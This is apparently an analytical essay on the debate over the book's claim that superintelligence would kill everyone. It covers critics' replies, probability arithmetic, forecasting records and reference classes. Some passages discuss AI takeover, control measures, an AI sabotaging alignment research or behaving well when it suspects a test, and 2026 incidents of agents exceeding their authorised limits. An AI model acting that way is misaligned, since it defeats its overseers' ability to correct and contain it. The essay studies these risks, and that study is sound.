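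He thought human evolution was a poor guide to how hard alignment is, because AI developers will be trying to make systems that keep pursuing the intended goals in unfamiliar surroundings. Evolution involved no comparable effort to make creatures keep maximising their offspring. Developers can also test an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to expose bad behaviour. They can partly inspect its internal workings, and they can train it not to want power, a desire that evolution often rewarded. Against counting arguments, he added that most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that this is little evidence about his chances of hitting it if he aims.

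One reader complained that MacAskill had left out half of the book's argument, the claim that some problems will appear only after an AI has reflected on its own goals or built other AIs, which makes them very hard to find by testing. Harms accepted several of MacAskill's points, including the one about counting. He thinks their remaining disagreement is about how incompetent people will be, and he offered to bet that the first company to reach human-level AI won't have prioritized careful training for strange situations.

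Finally, MacAskill objected to the proposal to make it illegal for companies to "charge ahead" with AI. He said it was extremely unlikely and could be harmful, because stopping the leading companies would let others catch up, leaving more companies in the race if development resumed too soon. He also said the proposal distracted from technical and political measures that people could take now.

In a long reply, Bensinger understood MacAskill to agree that companies were racing to build something that threatened the whole world, and to be "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". On this reading, MacAskill was relying on several doubtful assumptions, such as that progress would be smooth and that whoever built superintelligence would act wisely. Bensinger thought nobody could be much more than 90% confident in all of them together, which left at least a one-in-ten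 chance of ruin. He wrote that you would stop if you were about to put your family on a plane with that chance of crashing.

Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, all said he had misread the review. MacAskill agreed. He does not want governments to do nothing. He supports monitoring the computing power that companies use and thinks the ability to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable. He admitted he had worded one sentence about policy badly. He was also somewhat sympathetic to the complaint that the review had sounded too calm, and said he was happy to call the current situation "f-ing crazy".

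MacAskill described the existential risk from AI takeover as high but not extremely high, say 1% to 40%, and said his own estimate for AI was 1% to 10%, depending on the exact definition. Elsewhere, he puts existential risk this century a little below 20%, but that figure includes every way of ending up with a future of almost no value. These are all overall estimates, so he would presumably give a higher figure for the book's question, which assumes that superintelligence is built. But he doesn't believe that alignment is so hard that takeover is overwhelmingly likely, or that delaying AI by decades is the only useful response.

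Shlegeris later asked Bensinger privately how the misunderstanding had happened, and Bensinger published the conversation. Bensinger had associated MacAskill with unusually optimistic opinions, and had thought that "enormously important" might be a polite way to describe a 1 in 10,000 risk. "I think I was overconfident in my main guess," he said. He blamed this on knowing too little of MacAskill's other writing, and partly on MacAskill for playing down his worries. He still expected the review to mislead most of its readers, and Shlegeris still disagreed.

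The mistake has no bearing on whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but Shlegeris thought it was part of a pattern. He said that when someone argues that things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, people at MIRI often take them to be claiming that a particular plan guarantees it. A guarantee is easy to refute, because it takes only one plausible way for the plan to fail. But a critic of near-certainty only needs to claim that the plan might work, which is much harder to refute.

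### Why all the safety work would have to fail

Bensinger had said that MIRI considers today's research insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill's main question to Yudkowsky and Soares was how anyone could be so confident that it was insufficient, given that future work would have help from AIs close to human level and perhaps extra time. That time could come from control measures, which limit the harm an untrusted AI can do, or from deals with AIs that have the wrong goals.

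A commenter asked instead why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient. This is the right question for a government deciding whether to let companies go ahead, since it shouldn't allow a project that might kill everyone until it has good evidence of safety. But the question doesn't justify the book's confidence, because someone who doesn't know whether the work will be sufficient can't know that everyone will die.

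Bensinger does give a reason for expecting failure. When researchers try to correct an AI's behaviour today, he says, they mostly find shallow patches by trial and error and don't learn what caused the problem. He argues that doing much better would take a lot of intelligence, because it requires a deep new understanding of how these minds work. An AI clever enough to do that research would probably also notice that its own goals conflict with what people want, and might then no longer want to help. If people racing towards superintelligence work with weaker AIs, he expects them to make "basically" no progress on alignment and to mislead themselves instead.

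This argument works only if an AI can do useful alignment research before it has either the motive or the ability to sabotage that research. Nobody has measured either threshold. An AI might also work on something narrow, such as a tool for reading other AIs' goals, without being brilliant at everything.

Peter McCluskey, in *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, criticises the book on the same point. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people can't trust an AI to do alignment work before they have solved the alignment problem. McCluskey answers that there are many possible kinds of AI and many ways to find out what each can be trusted with, just as people trust each other with some things and not others. He doesn't think handing alignment to AI is the best strategy, but he is disappointed that the book declares it impossible without much argument. His charge is therefore mostly of the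 second kind.

Deals with AIs raise a similar problem. In MacAskill's example, a superintelligence wants only paperclips but dislikes risk, so it would rather have a guaranteed salary than gamble on taking over the world. Suppose the salary gives it 99% of the satisfaction that ruling the world would, and it thinks there is a 95% chance that people will keep paying. The deal is then worth

0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94, or 94%

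of the best possible outcome. If failure is worth nothing to it, the AI will accept the deal over a takeover attempt with a 70% chance of success, but it will refuse the deal if the attempt has a 99% chance. Harms makes this objection. Trusting humans is also risky, and for a strong enough AI, taking over may be the safer choice. Someone who is writing a paper with MacAskill on the subject conceded that the idea works only while rebellion looks less promising than payment. This person still thought it might hold for moderately powerful AIs, and that their labour might produce enough safety research before stronger ones arrived.

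So at least three kinds of help might be enough: control measures, deals and research by AI. If each had an independent 20% chance of saving humanity, the chance that all three failed would be 0.8³, or about 51%. To be 95% sure that all three would fail, someone would have to give each a chance of about 1.7% or less. These numbers are illustrative, but few people know enough about any of the three to rule it out so firmly.

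Near-certainty is easier to defend if the three share a weak point. They might all require people to find out what an AI wants. If there were only a 5% chance of learning how to do that in time, somebody could be 95% sure that all three would fail, without making a separate case against each. Harms says that deals depend on knowing whether the AI is lying, which people can't do reliably now and may never be able to do. McCluskey thinks the largest remaining obstacle to building an AI that accepts correction is observing whether it will. Both see much of the difficulty in the same place, but they disagree about how close researchers are to overcoming it. Control measures depend less on knowing what the AI wants, because they are designed for an AI that may be hostile, though they may not contain a superintelligence.

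Time is another possible weak point. A commenter on Shlegeris's review described his hope as going from alchemy to landing on the Moon at the first attempt in about three years, and considered this "only moderately crazy". MacAskill expects that once AI can do all AI research, it will make three to five years of progress, at present rates, in one year. He gives a 10–20% chance that progress will be much faster. Safety research could achieve a lot in a short period if it speeds up as much as everything else, but it will fall behind if it needs slow experiments or human judgement.

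None of this makes survival likely, but the book's confidence depends on a forecast about research that nobody has done, using AIs that nobody has built. MacAskill says he still hasn't seen the case for being sure of that forecast, and the replies to him give reasons for pessimism that fall well short of justifying certainty.

### Whether years of failure justify the confidence

Harms traces MIRI's pessimism to its years of failed attempts at solutions, an experience that a short book can't convey. According to Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares was using the term "AI alignment" by 2014 and spent the next decade working on the technical problem before giving up on that approach.

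This is a reasonable defence against the complaint that the book leaves things out. It is less helpful to a reader who wants to know what to believe, because it means the reader can't see the most important evidence. One person who responded to Harms thought Yudkowsky and Soares had largely not tried to explain why they were so confident.

People accept evidence they can't inspect all the time. A patient who can't interpret a scan still has good reason to listen to the radiologist. But a failed search is only strong evidence if the searchers would probably have succeeded had there been anything to find. Suppose someone begins with even odds on whether alignment is practically impossible with present knowledge or merely hard. If it is merely hard, suppose MIRI would have had a 10% chance of solving it by now. After learning that MIRI failed, the person should put the chance that it is practically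 impossible at

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

| Chance that MIRI would have succeeded if the problem were merely hard | Chance that it is practically impossible, after MIRI's failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 95% |

Someone would need enormous faith in MIRI to move from even odds to near-certainty because of its failure. MIRI is a small organisation that began its work long before today's language models existed, so its failure is weaker evidence of what thousands of researchers could do with those models or better ones. The failure is stronger evidence if MIRI's researchers learned why each approach failed and found the same obstacle every time. Outsiders could check this if MIRI published a clear account of what it tried and how each attempt failed.

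The commenter who made the comparison with the Moon landing had read or skimmed nearly every AI safety paper from 2024, and concluded that the field was still at the stage of alchemy, with no principled understanding of anything. Anyone willing to read those papers can already test that judgement. It supports the view that researchers aren't ready, but falls well short of showing that they can't become ready.

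Other people with similar experience have also reached different conclusions. Shlegeris used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares and once argued much as they do. MacAskill lists Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Christiano among those who broadly share his view that the risk is high but not extreme, though all three are more worried than he is. Harms, who works at MIRI, thinks that even with current techniques, developers might succeed in building an AI whose only aim is to let people correct it, if they were paranoid enough about training it. He still thinks the attempt would have a significant chance of killing everyone.

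A reader who can't judge the private evidence should let Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence raise their own estimate. But the reader should also give weight to the other experienced people, and the resulting estimate will be well short of 95%.

### Whether the size of the risk changes what to do

Yudkowsky and Soares say that even fifty-fifty odds would justify an aggressive international response. Soares told Exame that the book's title is like a warning that everyone will die if our bus goes over a cliff. A tree growing out of the cliff might catch the bus, he said, but it makes sense to stop first and discuss the exact odds later. Bensinger likewise told Shlegeris that agreement on slowing down and monitoring AI mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher.

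Shlegeris agreed that the weaker claims were what mattered for decisions. He said the book should therefore have emphasised them, and that its authors have little reason to complain when critics respond to the stronger claim at its centre.

MacAskill thinks the stronger claim could do harm. He favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each help a little. He worries that people who think only a worldwide ban can save them will neglect these measures, or will accept dangerous trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development so heavily that a small group could seize power. Others may decide that a ban will never happen and give up. He once tried to persuade a potential donor who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety, but failed because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, and considered that a dumb idea. MacAskill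 guessed that an article Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* was a big part of the reason.

A single conversation is weak evidence about the effect of a book that came out later, and MacAskill says he is fairly agnostic about whether Yudkowsky and Soares's message does more good than harm. But anyone with limited money or political influence does face the choice he describes.

Suppose a campaign for a worldwide halt has a 10% chance of succeeding, and success would remove the whole risk. The alternative is a package of partial measures that is sure to happen but would remove only some of the risk. The table shows how many percentage points each option takes off the risk.

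| Risk if people do neither | Halt with a 10% chance | Measures that cut the risk by a third | Measures that cut the risk by a fiftieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 6.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 95% | 9.5 points | 31.7 points | 1.9 points |

In this example, the choice between the measures and the halt depends only on whether the measures remove more than a tenth of the risk, not on how large the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks the measures cut it by a third should prefer the measures. Someone who puts it at 95% and thinks they cut it by a fiftieth should prefer the halt. If the two swapped their estimates of the risk, each should still prefer the same option as before.

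The two beliefs tend to go together, because thinking that safety work achieves little is a large part of why some people put the risk so high. One of MacAskill's commenters said that his "easier wins" were not wins, since they wouldn't bring the risk of takeover below 50%. The link also has a mathematical reason, which is that the same measures can remove a smaller share of a higher risk. Suppose a package of measures makes the odds of survival one and a half times as good, whatever they were before. A risk of 20% means survival odds of 4 to 1. These improve to 6 to 1, and the risk falls to about 14%. A risk of 95% means odds of 1 to 19. These improve to 1.5 to 19, and the risk falls only to about 93%. The measures remove more than a quarter of the risk in the first case and about a fortieth in the second. If safety work behaves like this, the level of risk does affect the choice, and the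 pessimist is right to put more into the halt.

Nothing forces people to choose only one. With a starting risk of 20%, a halt campaign and measures that cut the remaining risk by a third would together bring it down to

0.20 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.12, or 12%.

Harms supports MacAskill's approach on condition that it includes shutting down advanced AI training. He also worries that seeing many optimistic researchers at work will convince people that drastic action is unnecessary. Mowshowitz expects more good from lesser measures than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and thinks people who agree with him should promote those measures while saying that they would support the larger demand too. Whether campaigners for a ban make moderate proposals easier or harder to pass is a political question that a more accurate estimate of the chance of extinction wouldn't settle.

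The size of the risk matters more if a halt would itself do harm. The book's proposal would put anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 under international monitoring. Collier says mainstream safety organisations think such policies would wreck the world economy, if governments could enforce them at all. MacAskill goes back and forth on whether slowing AI down now would help, and currently leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress today is good, partly because society would recognise the danger sooner. Someone who thinks a halt lasting decades would be as bad as a 5% chance of extinction should want the halt if they put the risk at 20%, 50% or 95%, and oppose it if they put the risk at 2%.

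## Past predictions, historical comparisons and events since publication

Nobody can check the book's claim directly, because nobody has seen what a superintelligence does. The indirect evidence is how Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts turned out, what happened in similar cases, and how AI systems have behaved since the book came out. This evidence doesn't come close to supporting near-certain extinction, but it doesn't rule it out.

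### The nanotechnology forecast

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected that people would soon have molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes his writing from the time, in which he guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", a few years before the date he attributed to Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate. He also wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of a technology powerful enough to destroy the planet. He thought civilisation would keep changing until people either built a superintelligence or wiped themselves out, and he hoped the superintelligence would come first.

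Yudkowsky's date of 2010 was for the arrival of nanotechnology, and it was wrong. His forecast is easily misread as a prediction that everyone would be dead by then. His claim about what people would do with nanotechnology was conditional, like the book's thesis, and it remains untested because nobody has built the machines he had in mind.

Yudkowsky looked back on this period in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008). He had started to worry in 1997 or 1998, when other enthusiasts said that defending against nanotechnology would be easy. He thought this was foolish, because attackers had had the advantage ever since the atomic bomb. He criticises himself for not seeing the danger sooner and for then keeping his plan to build AI as fast as possible, now in order to beat nanotechnology, but not for having been too sure of disaster. In the comments, he added that neither nuclear weapons nor robotic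 weapons had struck him as likely to kill everyone, so he wasn't predicting extinction from every frightening technology.

*On Deference* lists other forecasts by Yudkowsky that went badly. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with some new insights and little computing power to build an AI that could rewrite itself. AI has instead advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better.

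The critic called these examples cherry-picked, and explained in a follow-up comment that they were the ones that had come to mind. He admitted that he hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, but stood by his view that Yudkowsky is biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some readers had compared bringing up the nanotechnology forecast to digging up somebody's bad school essay. He answered that few people that age decide a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation in response and spend years working there.

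Another commenter replied that people with clean records have often never made a large claim, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original thinkers. That is a good reason to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously, but it helps much less in deciding whether the probability of extinction is 50% or 99%, because someone can be the first to notice a danger and still exaggerate it. The same commenter thought there was a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident.

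Yudkowsky recalls that his probability of doom was "around the 50% range" in the early 2010s, so he became near-certain years after his first warnings about AI.

### The Olympiad disagreement

Yudkowsky did better in a disagreement with Christiano over whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in any year from 2022 to 2025. They discussed it in November 2021, and Christiano set out both forecasts the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They staked credibility rather than money. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

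In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had scored at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the announcement in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no internet and no tools, and it wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

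Some doubted whether this met the terms. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. On the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had been forecasting whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. A later comment on Christiano's post reports that the market resolved to "yes" and that he confirmed the result.

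A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. One common rule, the Brier score, takes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares its distance from the forecast. Yudkowsky's penalty is

(0.16 − 1)² ≈ 0.71,

and Christiano's is (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85. The logarithmic rule looks only at the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and adds one bit to the penalty each time that probability halves.

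| Forecast of gold | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Logarithmic penalty if no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.85 | 3.64 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.71 | 2.64 bits | 0.25 bits |
| A commenter, 30% | 0.49 | 1.74 bits | 0.51 bits |
| A coin flip, 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Yudkowsky scores better than Christiano on both rules, by exactly one bit on the second because he gave the result twice the probability. But he still gave it only a 16% chance, and a forecast of 50% would have scored better. Both men underestimated AI progress, as many other forecasters have, though Yudkowsky did so by less.

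Christiano considered how much one bit should change the weight people give to each man's opinion. Under the simplest rule, someone who had weighted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky's opinion twice the weight of Christiano's. A commenter thought this was far too strong, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested raising Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 5%. Christiano largely agreed and withdrew his advice to use the simple rule.

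Someone who gives equal weight to a view on which extinction is 95% likely and another on which it is 20% likely would estimate the chance at 57.5%. Doubling the relative weight of the first view would raise that estimate to 70%, but increasing it by 5% would raise it only to about 58%. The smaller change seems more sensible here, because Christiano described the forecast as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

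### Why the record settles so little

Even a long list of similar forecasts would reveal calibration slowly. Suppose that when one forecaster says 95%, the event happens 95% of the time, and when another says 95%, it happens only 80% of the time. If we don't know which of them we are dealing with, five correct predictions in a row favour the better one by only

(0.95 ÷ 0.80)⁵ ≈ 2.4 to 1.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 that someone is the better forecaster rather than the worse one would take 18 correct predictions in a row. A single miss would shift the odds by a factor of four towards the worse forecaster, who misses four times as often.

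Yudkowsky's record contains far fewer than 18 such predictions. He gave the Olympiad prediction a probability of 16%, and he attached no probability to his date for nanotechnology. We therefore can't work out how often he is right when he is 95% sure of something, let alone something about superintelligence. People can build the first superintelligence only once, so nobody can check his forecast against repeated trials.

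Yudkowsky's mistakes are still a reason for some caution. Several were predictions about how and when a technology would arrive. He and Soares now class such predictions as hard calls and avoid them in the book. Readers who trust the distinction between easy and hard calls can discount most of these mistakes, but those who think he called the danger from nanotechnology virtually certain on thin evidence will worry that he is doing the same with AI.

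### Failed predictions and lost species

Another approach is to take the outside view, which means finding a set of similar past cases (a reference class) and asking how often they ended in disaster.

The most familiar past predictions of this kind are failed predictions of the end of the world. The Christian Science Monitor's *Judgment Day?* lists several, including the preacher Samuel Snow's claim, based on the Book of Daniel, that the end would come on 22 October 1844. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the recorded failure rate could only be 100%. Most of these predictions were also based on scripture, and their failure is very weak evidence about an argument concerning machines.

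Predictions of smaller disasters would make a fairer comparison, since people survive to record the ones that come true, but it isn't always clear which ones failed. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky recalls growing up with a book that answered predictions of famine by Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome, a group that warned about the limits of economic growth. A commenter objected that the Club of Rome had been writing about the early 21st century, and that its critics had misrepresented it as predicting disaster within a few years.

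Figures based on the fate of other species are much more alarming. Zach Freitas-Groff collects them in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, along with data on five other reference classes. He describes the work as rough and wants people to use it as a starting point, then adjust for the arguments about AI.

He asks what usually happens to existing species when a much more intelligent one appears. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions that the others caused. Averaged over all eight, the losses come to about 6% of megafauna species per great ape species. He repeats the calculation for all primates, and for genera, which are groups of closely related species.

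| Newcomers included | Megafauna species lost per newcomer | Megafauna genera lost per newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| All great apes | 6.3% | 17% |
| All primates | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Estimates based on the same wave of extinctions therefore differ by a factor of about 600. Which row applies depends on whether superintelligence would be like humans or like just another clever animal. Freitas-Groff quotes Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. That is a reason to doubt that greater intelligence always brings control. But the book concerns an AI that can invent technology and make long plans, so the first row seems the closest match.

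### Freitas-Groff's other classes

Freitas-Groff treats past inventions differently, because none of them has killed everyone. He starts with a standard assumption about an unknown rate, called a Beta (0.5, 0.5) prior, and updates it with each invention that people survived. After *n* survivals, the estimated chance that the next such invention causes extinction is

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1).

This comes to about 6% with seven kinds of threatening invention and about 0.6% with 80 individual inventions. His own figures cover almost exactly this range, depending on what he counts as a threatening invention. He warns that the answer also depends heavily on the starting assumption. Our survival so far is weak evidence, because even if each of seven inventions had had a 49% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had about a 1% chance of surviving all seven.

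For each class, he estimated the risk over ten years, over 50 years and over the AI's whole existence. These are his 50-year figures.

| Reference class | What he measures | Lowest to highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more intelligent or capable species | Share of other species lost | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
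| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 4.7–50% | 20% |

The last row is about control, so he leaves it out of his extinction estimate. Combining the other rows, he puts the chance that superhuman AI causes extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The arithmetic mean of his estimates is about 4%, and the geometric mean, which gives very low estimates more influence, is about 0.03%. He expects AI to end up controlling a much larger share of the world's resources, averaging 16–26%.

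Freitas-Groff concludes that most reference classes don't support a probability of doom above one half, though he gives most weight to species, the class that produces the highest figure for extinction. But the averages obscure how little some classes have in common with a superintelligence. A recalled car has no goals, and an asteroid can't respond when people try to stop it.

### Reference-class tennis

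Critics of the outside view say that each side will answer the other with whichever reference class suits it, which they call reference-class tennis. Yudkowsky has complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end a conversation. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his data on extinction, only the losses of other species and the defects in consumer products ever go above 50%, and a defective product is a poor comparison for a superintelligence.

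Even his highest figure, 67% for genera of megafauna, is well short of near-certainty. Someone could reach 100% by choosing only the other human species, such as the Neanderthals, which have all died out. But scientists still argue about how much our ancestors contributed to those extinctions, and several of those species left descendants by interbreeding with us.

His collection leaves out conquest by stronger human groups, which points towards takeover without extinction. The Spanish conquest of Mexico destroyed the Aztec state, and enormous numbers of people died, mostly from disease, but the survivors have millions of descendants today. But conquerors usually wanted workers, taxes or converts, and a superintelligence might want none of these. Conquest is therefore good evidence that a much stronger group can seize power, but poor evidence about whether an AI would let the losers live.

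None of these comparisons gives 95% without a very selective choice, so the choice of reference class doesn't completely decide the answer. But people choose between classes by asking what a superintelligence would want and be able to do, which brings them back to the book's argument. Reference classes are a good reason not to start near certainty, though they can't show that it would be wrong to end up there given a strong enough argument.

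### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised limits several times, and in some cases reached other organisations' computer systems. People discovered what the agents had done and stopped them. These agents take many steps towards a goal with little supervision, so their behaviour is more relevant to the book than a chatbot's rude answer.

The companies that build these systems also assess how likely their own models are to cause harm through bad goals. Each assessment covers a particular model with particular safeguards. Anthropic said, for example, that the final version of Claude Opus 4 behaved roughly in line with models already in use, which is not a claim about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept every reassuring assessment without changing their minds, because they never said that today's models would kill everyone. A company also has an interest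 in finding its own product safe enough to sell.

None of Yudkowsky, Soares, MacAskill, Shlegeris or Alexander appears to have published a new probability of extinction and given these incidents as the reason. Soares was still telling Scripps News in September 2026 that he meant literally everyone. Christiano warned that month of a "meaningful risk" in the very near term, but gave no number to compare with his 2023 estimate of 22% for takeover. Greenblatt revised some of his figures after publishing his notes on takeover, but they concern how many people would die if AI had already taken over.

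Christiano handled the Olympiad better than anyone has handled the incidents, because he wrote down in advance what he would conclude. Without such a commitment, both sides can claim afterwards that events supported them. Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also said it would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

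Both sides have a case. A pessimist can point out that agents broke rules their developers had tried to train into them. An optimist can answer that people caught the agents, and that developers learn to prevent worse failures this way. How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what they think each view would lead us to expect. The table uses illustrative numbers for two people who both start out 50% sure that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal.

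| What the person believes | Chance of misbehaviour that people catch, if the fatal view is right | Chance of it, if the hopeful view is right | New probability of the fatal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour would surprise an optimist | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% | 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% | 59% |
| Successful containment would surprise a pessimist | 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% | 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 81% | 44% |

In each product, the first number is the chance that agents would have misbehaved by now, and the second is the chance that people would have caught them. The two people saw the same events and reasoned correctly, but their estimates moved slightly in opposite directions.

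Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that containment shouldn't surprise them, because they expect people to be able to stop weak AIs. They think the trouble comes when an AI is too strong for anyone to stop. The evidence is also biased, because a list of incidents leaves out any misbehavior that nobody noticed. The list would look the same whether people had caught every case or only half.

### What could lower the confidence

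In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments and parables instead of evidence. They have a stake in whether the book is right because, as they say at the start, their critics think the work the three of them do will destroy the world. Still, they are right to ask what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect to see if the book were wrong.

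One defence is that the thesis is about superintelligence and predicts little that people could observe beforehand. If so, the lack of clear evidence today isn't a reason to reject it. But near-certainty is then also harder to justify, because events so far can lend little support to a theory that makes few predictions about them.

There is also a simple rule about evidence that applies to any belief. If one result of a test would make someone more confident, the opposite result has to make them less confident. Suppose a person is 95% sure of the thesis and expects a 90% chance that the next generation of AI agents will misbehave badly. If that would raise their confidence to 97%, then good behaviour must lower it to

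(0.95 − 0.90 × 0.97) ÷ 0.10 = 0.77, or 77%.

Anyone who treats the incidents of 2026 as support for the book should therefore also say how much a few years without such incidents would count against it.

Kraus's review for Lawfare raises three open questions, and the one people can learn most about is what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. A few possible observations from that period ought to reduce near-certainty. Researchers might solve a problem that defeated MIRI, such as how to build an AI that lets people correct it, and find that the solution still works as the AI becomes more capable. That would weaken the case for pessimism that MIRI draws from its years of failure. AIs too weak to be dangerous might do useful alignment research that people can check, although Bensinger expects such research to achieve almost nothing. Increasingly capable agents might also pass up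 real opportunities to gain power when they had good reason to think nobody was watching.

The last of these would be the hardest to interpret, because a clever AI with bad goals might suspect it was being tested and behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably give it little weight anyway, since they doubt that lessons from weak AIs carry over to superintelligence.

The thesis assumes present understanding of AI, so a breakthrough in that understanding would make humanity safer but would not be evidence against the thesis. Evidence against it has to show that training roughly like today's produces acceptable goals even though people understand that training poorly.

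Yudkowsky has named some events that could happen before superintelligence and would fit Christiano's view of how AI will develop better than his own. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he listed ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. But he has since told Collier that his case for extinction doesn't depend on a sudden leap, so it isn't clear how much an economic boom would change his mind about the outcome.

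Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth but found it hard to write fair terms, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and then he would have little use for the winnings. They had also looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, so that Yudkowsky could get credit for a surprising prediction. Christiano reported that they couldn't find any such clean disagreement that would be settled in time.
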